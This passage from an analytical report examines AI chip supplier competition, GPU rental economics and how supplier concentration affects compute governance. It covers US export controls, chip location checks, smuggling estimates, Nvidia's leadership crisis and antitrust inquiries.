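This is also the case in which competition would finally lower rents. With enough chips to meet demand, customers could compare prices, and Nvidia would have to choose between its margin and its market share. But a price war could ruin the startups that helped start it. At Cerebras's adjusted margin of 41 percent, a machine that sells for $100 costs the company $59. If Nvidia cut its prices by 44 percent and Cerebras had to match the cut, Cerebras would sell the machine for $56 and lose $3. AMD, with costs of about $45 on the same $100, would still make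 about $11. Lower prices would therefore hurt the smallest rivals most, except where customers pay extra for something Nvidia can't offer.

If demand fell, cloud companies that borrowed to buy GPUs would be in trouble first, because their loan payments stay the same when rents drop. *The Pump Before the Dump* (Waters, 2026) reports that CoreWeave's bonds due in 2031 yield about 18 percent and that the debt of another cloud company, Nscale, grew from $137 million to $5.5 billion in three months. At 18 percent interest instead of 10, an hour on a GPU in the earlier example would cost $2.49 instead of $2.01, which would cancel most of the saving from a lower Nvidia margin.

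There are already signs of weaker demand. Brokers say some AI startups are quietly trying to rent out spare servers, The Information reports in *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need*. Prices for multiyear leases have fallen a lot, according to World Journal's *AI開發商後悔租借太多算力 開始轉售彌補損失*, although the main rental indexes have stayed fairly steady. Those indexes mostly cover specialist cloud companies, so they could miss a change at the hyperscalers. Anthropic has reportedly declined to renew a lease on about 50,000 H200s from SpaceX, which is now offering them at around $5 an hour.

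That price still looks high compared with last January's. Ornn's recent rental price for an H200 was $6.53. If that was still 160 percent above January's level, the chip rented for about $2.50 then. Rents could fall far before most GPUs stopped covering their costs.

A slump would hurt Nvidia later than the cloud companies, but Nvidia could lose much more money. It would still owe its suppliers for parts it had ordered, and its guarantees for customers could cost it up to $118 billion. According to Waters, it has already reduced its commitments to smaller cloud companies from $36 billion to $32 billion and made them conditional on the companies finding financing. A slump would also threaten startups, especially Cerebras, whose order book depends on OpenAI.

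The most likely case for 2027 seems to be that large, well-connected clusters stay scarce while small ones become cheaper to rent. Nvidia expects its revenue to grow about 75 percent in its next fiscal year, and most new factories will open too late to change much before 2028. Memory prices will help distinguish the other two cases. If memory prices fall first and rents follow, the likely cause is new supply. If rents for large clusters fall for several months while memory stays expensive, lower demand for compute is the more likely cause.

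## What supplier concentration means for governing AI through chips

Compute governance regulates AI by using access to AI chips or knowledge of how they are used. It is easier when a regulator deals with only a few companies, so the competition that buyers want could make AI harder to govern. How much harder depends on whether the new competitors design, make or own chips.

### Why governments can control compute

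*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) makes the best-known argument, which is that compute is easier to govern than the other things AI developers need: data, algorithms and skilled people. Compute is detectable because a large training run takes thousands of chips in a building that draws a lot of power. It is excludable because a supplier can refuse to hand over a chip, while anyone with a copy of some code can pass it on. It is quantifiable because a regulator can count chips and look up their speed. Its supply chain is also concentrated, with Nvidia, TSMC, ASML and a few cloud companies each dominating a step.

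Competition among suppliers directly changes only the last of these four properties. A data center with 100,000 chips would draw as much power whether one company or 50 had designed them. But with 50 companies, the regulator would have to check 50 sellers, and a single careless one could undo the work of the rest.

Sastry and colleagues describe how this control can help governments see who is building advanced AI, steer compute towards some projects and away from others, and enforce rules. Compute controls work much better for the training of large models than for their use, because a single copy of a finished model needs few chips. They do not work at all for small models that run on phones and laptops.

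Each of the main tools relies on a different kind of concentration:

| Tool | Concentration it relies on | If custom chips gain share | If startups gain share | If Chinese designers gain share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Export controls on chips | Design and manufacture | Little change | More exporters to check | Buyers have a source outside the controls |
| Controls on chipmaking equipment | Manufacture | No change | No change | The controls matter more |
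| Location checks in chips | Design | A few more large designers must add them | Many small designers must add them | Their chips have no checks |
| Customer checks by clouds | Ownership | Easier if the chips stay with hyperscalers | Depends on who buys the chips | Chinese clouds don't take part |
| Rules based on training compute | Ownership, for verification | Little change | Little change | Harder to verify |

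### Export controls on chips

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) revised the rules a year later. The bureau, part of the Commerce Department, measures chips mainly by total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = peak trillions of operations per second × bits per operation

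An H100 performs about 1,980 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is about 15,800.

In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security loosened the controls. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) ended the presumption that it would refuse a license to sell chips such as the H200 to China. The Bureau now reviews applications case by case for chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The seller must show that American customers won't have to wait longer, and China can receive at most half as much of a product's total computing power as the United States does. Few sales followed, and Nvidia has since stopped selling H200s in China.

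Congress wants to tighten the controls again. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that congressional leaders have agreed to attach three bills to the annual defense bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. One of them, the AI Overwatch Act, would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. None of the three had become law by early December.

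The Commerce Department acted first, with a rule in November 2026 that requires licenses for advanced chips going to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The rule also formally ends the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system from the last days of the Biden administration that the government never enforced. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds that the rule covers the United Arab Emirates, except for deals that involve only preapproved companies.

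These controls apply to a chip's performance, not its brand, so they would still work if Google or Amazon took share from Nvidia. Custom chips may even be easier to control, because their designers keep most of them in their own data centers.

Startups would be harder for a small agency to supervise, and export controls could hurt them more than they hurt Nvidia. Cerebras once got most of its revenue from a single Abu Dhabi company. Nvidia can lose a country's orders and sell the same chips elsewhere, but a startup that dependent on one foreign customer could go bankrupt waiting for a license.

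The November rule may also concentrate ownership further. In the five countries, companies headquartered in the United States don't need a license if the required monthly reports are filed. An American hyperscaler can therefore expand in Malaysia more easily than a Malaysian cloud company. That favors rented TPUs and Trainium chips over the Nvidia systems that local companies buy.

The main gap in American chip controls is that they don't stop Chinese designers such as Huawei from selling their own chips. Selling more Nvidia chips in China might slow Huawei's growth, but it would give China more compute in the meantime. For now, Huawei can't meet demand even in China, so the controls still limit how much compute China has.

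### Controls on chipmaking equipment

Controls on chipmaking equipment don't depend on who designs the chips, because every foundry that wants to make the most advanced chips efficiently needs ASML's EUV machines. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) extended American controls on chipmaking equipment, including some made abroad with American technology.

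China can still buy many older machines, and ASML expects about 20 percent of its 2026 revenue to come from China. The Match Act, another of the three bills, would make American allies restrict more of these sales (The Korea Times, *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill*, 2026). Eastland reports that the United States would first negotiate with the allies and then impose its own controls on their companies. Lawmakers softened the bill to let companies keep servicing restricted machines already in China with American permission.

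If Huawei gains share, equipment controls become more important, because they limit how many chips SMIC can make for it. They also give Chinese equipment makers a protected market, much as the chip controls did for Huawei. That is a long-term risk, since ASML needed decades to develop EUV machines. Over the next few years, equipment controls will probably limit China's compute more than any measure aimed at chip designers.

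### Location checks

The third bill, the Chip Security Act, would require exported AI chips to have a way to confirm their location. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026) lists the options as inspections, sworn statements from companies, or a signal from the chip. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, found that the signal would be the cheapest.

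One version measures how long a chip takes to answer a message. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes how a trusted server at a known place contacts the chip, which proves its identity with a cryptographic key. Signals travel through optical fiber at about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so a reply within 5 milliseconds means the signal traveled at most 1,000 kilometers round trip and the chip is no more than 500 kilometers away. A reply from Shanghai to a server in Kuala Lumpur, about 3,700 kilometers away, would take at least 37 milliseconds. A fast reply is good evidence that the chip is where it should be, but a slow one proves little because networks are often congested.

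Even a perfect check only shows where a chip is and can't switch it off. Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the bill, plans to propose a stricter law next year requiring advanced chips to verify a license before connecting.

Nvidia has begun checking where its chips are without a law requiring it. On November 30 it announced that some overseas cloud companies would have to run Fleet Intelligence, its software for tracking chips, and that it would check customers' sites after delivery. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that the software covers more than 100,000 GPUs, which is less than two weeks of Nvidia's shipments at the end of 2025.

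Design concentration helps most here because one company can put the same check on most of the world's new accelerators. With more designers, each would have to build its own check, and the cost per chip would be highest for startups with small sales. A shared open standard would remove much of that disadvantage. Without one, a law requiring the check could protect Nvidia from small rivals.

### Customer checks by cloud companies

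Until November 2026, Chinese companies could generally rent Nvidia chips in foreign data centers. The November rule requires a license for advanced chips going to any data center that gives Chinese companies access to more than 12 million TPP in total. According to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), that is the peak computing power of about 750 H100s. The rule also covers companies from Russia, Iran, North Korea and other restricted countries.

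The rule requires chip sellers to check on their customers. A seller must obtain records of how a foreign data center verifies who owns its customers, and the bureau treats a refusal to provide them as a warning sign. The rule also covers chips that are already installed, so data centers that were serving restricted customers before it came out have 90 days from November 19 to get a license. The rule exempts computing used only for commercial systems that recommend things such as products or videos.

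Customer checks depend on concentrated ownership of compute. The five hyperscalers own 71 percent of the compute that Epoch AI tracks, so good checks at those companies would cover most of it. The same staff can check who uses the chips whether they come from Nvidia, Google or Cerebras. Chips that a startup sold to dozens of small clouds would be harder to follow, but the same is true of chips that Nvidia sells to small clouds.

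With good checks, governments would also have a better idea of how much compute there is to control. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimated in April 2026 that China had access to about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, including chips it rents abroad. Two researchers reached that figure independently by different methods, but the article says it is very unlikely to be accurate to much better than a factor of ten. It attributes the uncertainty mostly to smuggling and rented compute.

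### Rules based on training compute

Some laws apply to AI models themselves, and which models they cover depends on training compute. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, sets its threshold at 10²⁶. The United States had a federal reporting requirement from October 2023, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The November rule also removed a control on exporting the weights of the most advanced models.

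An H100 running at 40 percent of its peak 8-bit speed performs about 8 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. At that rate, 10,000 H100s would take about 145 days to reach California's threshold. That many chips made up only 0.05 percent of the world's compute at the end of 2025. Such a run no longer stands out as it did when there were far fewer chips, so a regulator has to rely on reports from the developer and its cloud provider.

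The thresholds in different rules also don't match. At the same 40 percent utilization, the 750 H100s that the November rule allows could perform about 1.9 × 10²⁵ operations in a year. Training a model with that much compute would bring it under the EU's rules for systemic risk, but it is only about a fifth of California's threshold.

A change in Nvidia's market share would hardly affect these laws, because an operation counts the same on any chip. A Chinese model trained on Huawei chips would also fall under the EU's rules if its developer offered it in Europe, but European regulators would have trouble checking the developer's figures.

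### Inference chips under rules written for GPUs

Rules based on peak operations work reasonably well for GPUs but badly for SRAM chips. The Groq 3's main strength is memory speed, which its TPP of about 9,800 doesn't reflect. The January 2026 rule is meant to account for memory speed, but the bureau's definition counts only connections to DRAM, which includes HBM but not SRAM. Read literally, the definition counts the Groq 3's SRAM bandwidth as zero.

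The definition misses the feature that makes the Groq 3 valuable, but Nvidia might still find it hard to sell the chip to China. According to its summary, the rule applies only to chips that were on sale in the United States in January 2026, before the Groq 3 came out, and the government can refuse any license.

Cerebras has the opposite problem. The rule looks at each chip separately, and Cerebras's wafer-sized chip has a TPP of about 250,000, far above the limit of 21,000. A total for a whole data center, as in the November rule, treats the designs more evenly. This is what 12 million TPP amounts to with each chip:

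| Chip | Number of chips | Total memory (gigabytes) | Total memory bandwidth (terabytes per second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 758 | 60,600 | 2,500 |
| Groq 3 | 1,220 | 610 | 183,000 |
| Cerebras WSE-3 | 48 | 2,100 | 1,000,000 |

For the same TPP, the wafers have about 400 times the memory bandwidth of the H100s. But the H100s could hold 75 copies of the 800-gigabyte DeepSeek V4 Pro, while the wafers could hold only two and the Groq chips couldn't hold one. A limit on peak operations therefore understates how useful SRAM chips are for getting fast answers from small models, but not how useful they are for serving a large model to many people.

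Counting SRAM bandwidth too would create a new problem, because ordinary processors and GPUs also have some SRAM, which they read very quickly. It might be better to measure how many tokens per second a system can produce with a few standard models. This would be harder than checking a specification sheet, but the January rule already requires an independent laboratory to test chips before export.

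Training thresholds leave out almost all inference. DeepSeek V4 Pro needs about 98 billion operations per token, two for each weight it uses, so a company could generate a quadrillion tokens with it before its inference added up to 10²⁶ operations. This omission matters more as developers get better results by letting models work longer on each task. Reinforcement learning also blurs the line between training and inference, because a model generates many attempts at a task and learns from the better ones. An inference chip could produce those attempts, and a rule that counted only the work of training chips would miss them.

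### How well the controls have worked

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that by the end of 2025 China had received chips equivalent to about 660,000 H100s in violation of American controls, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The middle figure is about 3 percent of the world's compute and roughly a third of China's.

The range is wide mainly because nobody knows how much smuggling goes undetected. Court cases and press investigations describe nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents of missing or diverted chips. Courts haven't yet tested most of those claims, and some of the chips may never have reached China. Epoch AI assumes that the known cases are about a quarter of all diversion, a figure based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud.

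Trade statistics are also consistent with large-scale diversion of servers through Malaysia to China. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. The $3.2 billion difference doesn't prove diversion, because two countries often classify the same shipment differently, and goods that only pass through a port may appear in one country's figures and not the other's.

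A rack with 72 Blackwell chips recently turned up in a Shanghai data center, and its assembler, Gigabyte of Taiwan, used serial numbers to trace it to a customer in Malaysia. According to The Rakyat Post's *Banned Nvidia Chips Found In China Came Through Malaysia* (2026), Gigabyte had the required export permits and the customer's signed promise not to resell to restricted countries. This paperwork didn't keep the rack out of China, and Malaysia's government admits that it has no specific law against such re-exports.

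In March 2026, American prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others over about $2.5 billion of servers. Their trial has moved to March 2027. Prosecutors did not charge Supermicro, which says it was a victim. Outlook India's *Restricted AI Chips, Third-Country Routes* describes another American case, worth more than $300 million, and several seizures in Malaysia. It also cites an investigation by The Information that linked a network around the Singapore cloud company Megaspeed to about 240,000 diverted chips. Reuters couldn't verify that figure, and Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

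The government was slow to close some of the gaps. In May 2026 it told companies that Chinese-owned subsidiaries abroad also needed licenses. *US closes loophole that allowed Chinese-owned subsidiaries located outside China* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reports that such subsidiaries may have bought hundreds of thousands of servers by then, though that figure comes from a single unnamed source.

All this diversion happened while Nvidia was the dominant designer, so having one main seller did not prevent it. Nvidia's dominance may have helped smugglers find buyers, because almost any AI company can use its GPUs. A stolen TPU or Cerebras wafer would be worth much less to a buyer without the supplier's software and support.

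The November rule affected lawful buyers immediately. The Rakyat Post reports that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to pause server shipments to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia. In the bank CIMB's worst case, the restrictions would take 0.19 percentage points off Malaysia's economic growth in 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls*. When one company supplies most of the chips, a rule can take effect across a region within days, but lawful buyers have no other supplier to turn to. It is too early to say whether the rule has reduced diversion.

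### The risks of relying on one company

Nvidia has a strong interest in the rules it helps to enforce. In 2025 it led a lobbying campaign, with White House support, against the Gain AI Act, which would have let American companies buy AI chips before Chinese companies could. Senator Jim Banks, who sponsored the bill, says Nvidia spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists.

Nvidia's expertise gives it influence too. In March 2026 its industry association called the location checks in the Chip Security Act untested and potentially unworkable. Foster says Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that the company could do such checks. Nvidia hasn't confirmed his account, and he has nothing in writing. A government with several large suppliers could at least ask another one whether a feature was possible.

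Nvidia also benefits from chip sales wherever the chips end up. In 2025 Huang said there was no evidence of AI chip diversion, and in October 2026 the company described the known cases as a drop in the ocean next to the capacity China already has. That description is hard to accept because, according to Epoch AI, the publicly alleged cases alone involve about a quarter as much compute as China bought legally or made itself. Nvidia's lawful sales to China still brought in $2.4 billion in the quarter to October, but this was only 2 percent of its revenue.

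Competition wouldn't end such conflicts of interest. Nvidia's rivals want export sales too, and a startup short of cash might be more tempted by a doubtful order than Nvidia is. But no single rival's interests could matter as much to the whole economy as Nvidia's do.

Huang's resignation on November 12, 2026 showed how important Nvidia has become. He left after reports of extramarital affairs, including one with a former Megaspeed executive whom US officials suspect of working for Chinese intelligence. China's government calls the espionage claims unfounded. Scripps News reports that Nvidia's new chair ruled out Huang's return on November 17, the day the company announced record revenue. Six days later the board voted unanimously to bring him back, though its investigation continues. Stanciuc (2026), in *‘I can’t wait to get back to work’*, reports that information from senior US officials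 had left the board confident he posed no national security risk.

In between, Nvidia's shares fell by a third from their level on November 9, and the S&P 500 dropped to more than 10 percent below its recent high. On the day Huang returned, Nvidia rose 31.5 percent and the index 4.7 percent, according to The Korea Times' *Nvidia's comeback bet*. Investors were already worried about an AI bubble, so his resignation doesn't explain the whole fall. The one-day rebound is better evidence of how much his return mattered to them. If Nvidia made up 7 percent of the index, its own rise would account for 2.2 of the index's 4.7 percentage points, and other companies would account for the rest.

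President Trump pressed the board to reinstate Huang and said the falling market had probably influenced him. The most serious problem with relying on one supplier is that a government afraid of a market crash will find it hard to punish the company, even over national security.

The crisis also exposed a weakness in the supply chain, which may depend on Huang personally. Elon Musk claimed that many of Nvidia's supply deals were handshake agreements with Huang and that some would be lost without him. Huang himself has said that Nvidia has no contract with TSMC. The risk may be smaller than Musk suggested, because Nvidia reports large purchase commitments and kept operating normally while Huang was away.

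Oversight improved in some ways after the scandal involving Nvidia's chief executive. The Commerce Department issued its rule four days after Huang resigned, Nvidia set up a board committee on export controls, and the three bills gained support. But these measures had been under discussion for months or years, and sped up only because of the scandal.

### Competition investigations

The US Justice Department has been investigating Nvidia for years, under Presidents Biden and Trump. NDTV's *Exclusive-US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say* reports that officials have asked about Nvidia's acquisitions, investments and sales practices, and whether the company pressures customers. They are also asking whether buying Hugging Face would give Nvidia control of a main channel for distributing AI models. The investigation covers Nvidia's December 2025 purchase of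 SchedMD, whose open-source software assigns work to the machines in many supercomputers.

The Justice Department is also investigating whether Nvidia chose to take a license and hire Groq's founder as a way to avoid antitrust review, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *The Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia structured its Groq deal*. Nvidia says that Groq still runs and funds its own cloud business, according to International Business Times Australia's *Nvidia Shares Fall 2.4%*. That addresses only part of the concern, since Groq no longer has the team that designed its chips. None of these inquiries had led to a lawsuit by early December.

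France's competition authority had almost completed its long-running case against Nvidia in July, according to *France’s antitrust probe into Nvidia is nearing its end, regulator says* (Stanciuc, 2026). China's market regulator announced a preliminary finding in September 2025 that Nvidia had broken conditions it accepted when it bought the networking company Mellanox in 2020. The regulator made the announcement during trade talks with the United States. Two months later, the White House said China had agreed to end its investigations of American chip companies, so China's case reflects trade bargaining more than concern about competition.

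Antitrust cases against Nvidia could help startups without weakening export controls. An order that stopped Nvidia from tying its products together or buying its rivals would leave every chip subject to the same export licenses. But a ban on deals like Groq's could reduce investment in chip startups, because the hope of such a payout draws investors to them.

### Moving control to foundries and clouds

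If concentration among chip designers helps oversight but gives one company too much power, governments could apply controls at the manufacturing stage instead. The largest designers outside China all depend on TSMC to make their chips, so controls at TSMC would work equally well whether Nvidia had 90 percent of the market or 30 percent.

The United States has begun to build such a system. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) made foundries and packaging companies more responsible for checking their customers. They must presume that certain advanced chips are restricted AI chips unless an approved or authorized designer ordered them or other evidence shows otherwise. The November 2026 rule narrows the exceptions and requires a license for any destination if the designer is neither approved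 nor authorized.

This could burden startups. Holland & Knight warns that designers based outside Taiwan and a list of mostly allied countries can't get the simpler "authorized" status and face immediate disruption unless they already have approval. Israel, which has many chip startups, isn't on the list. Nvidia has a large legal department to handle such rules, while a startup could miss its place in TSMC's production schedule waiting for an answer. To keep competition open, the bureau would need firm deadlines and criteria that don't depend on a designer's size.

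A foundry knows who designed a chip and how many it made, but not where they end up. Cloud companies know who rents the chips they own, but they can't tell how many others exist. A regulator could combine this information in a registry of AI chips, an idea that Sastry and colleagues explore. Server makers would record each sale by serial number, as Gigabyte did, and owners would report the chips they have. The regulator would then need an explanation for any chips that the foundry had made but no owner had reported.

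The registry would have to be accurate. Epoch AI's middle estimate is that about 3 percent of the world's compute has been diverted, which could go unnoticed if ordinary mistakes left 5 percent of chips unaccounted for. The five hyperscalers should be able to keep good records, so most of the uncertainty would be in the 29 percent of compute that other companies own. Location checks and inspections would be most useful there.

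Such a system would still concentrate power in governments and cloud companies instead of Nvidia. The United States could use its influence over TSMC to deny chips to an ally in a trade dispute. Cloud companies would learn even more about AI labs that compete with them. Sastry and colleagues recommend leaving small-scale computing alone, protecting privacy, reviewing thresholds regularly and giving companies procedural safeguards. A right to appeal refused licenses would especially help startups, which can't withstand a long delay.

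Competition among chip designers that use TSMC or Samsung would probably weaken oversight only slightly. It would make location checks harder to introduce, but a common standard could mostly solve that. It would also give governments other suppliers to turn to if they needed to discipline Nvidia.

Neither TSMC nor the American hyperscalers handle chips from Chinese foundries, so controls on those companies don't reach them. If SMIC could supply many countries with good AI chips, controls at TSMC would be much less effective, whoever designed the chips made there. SMIC's output in the early 2030s will therefore matter more for compute governance than whether Nvidia has 60 or 30 percent of the rest of the market.
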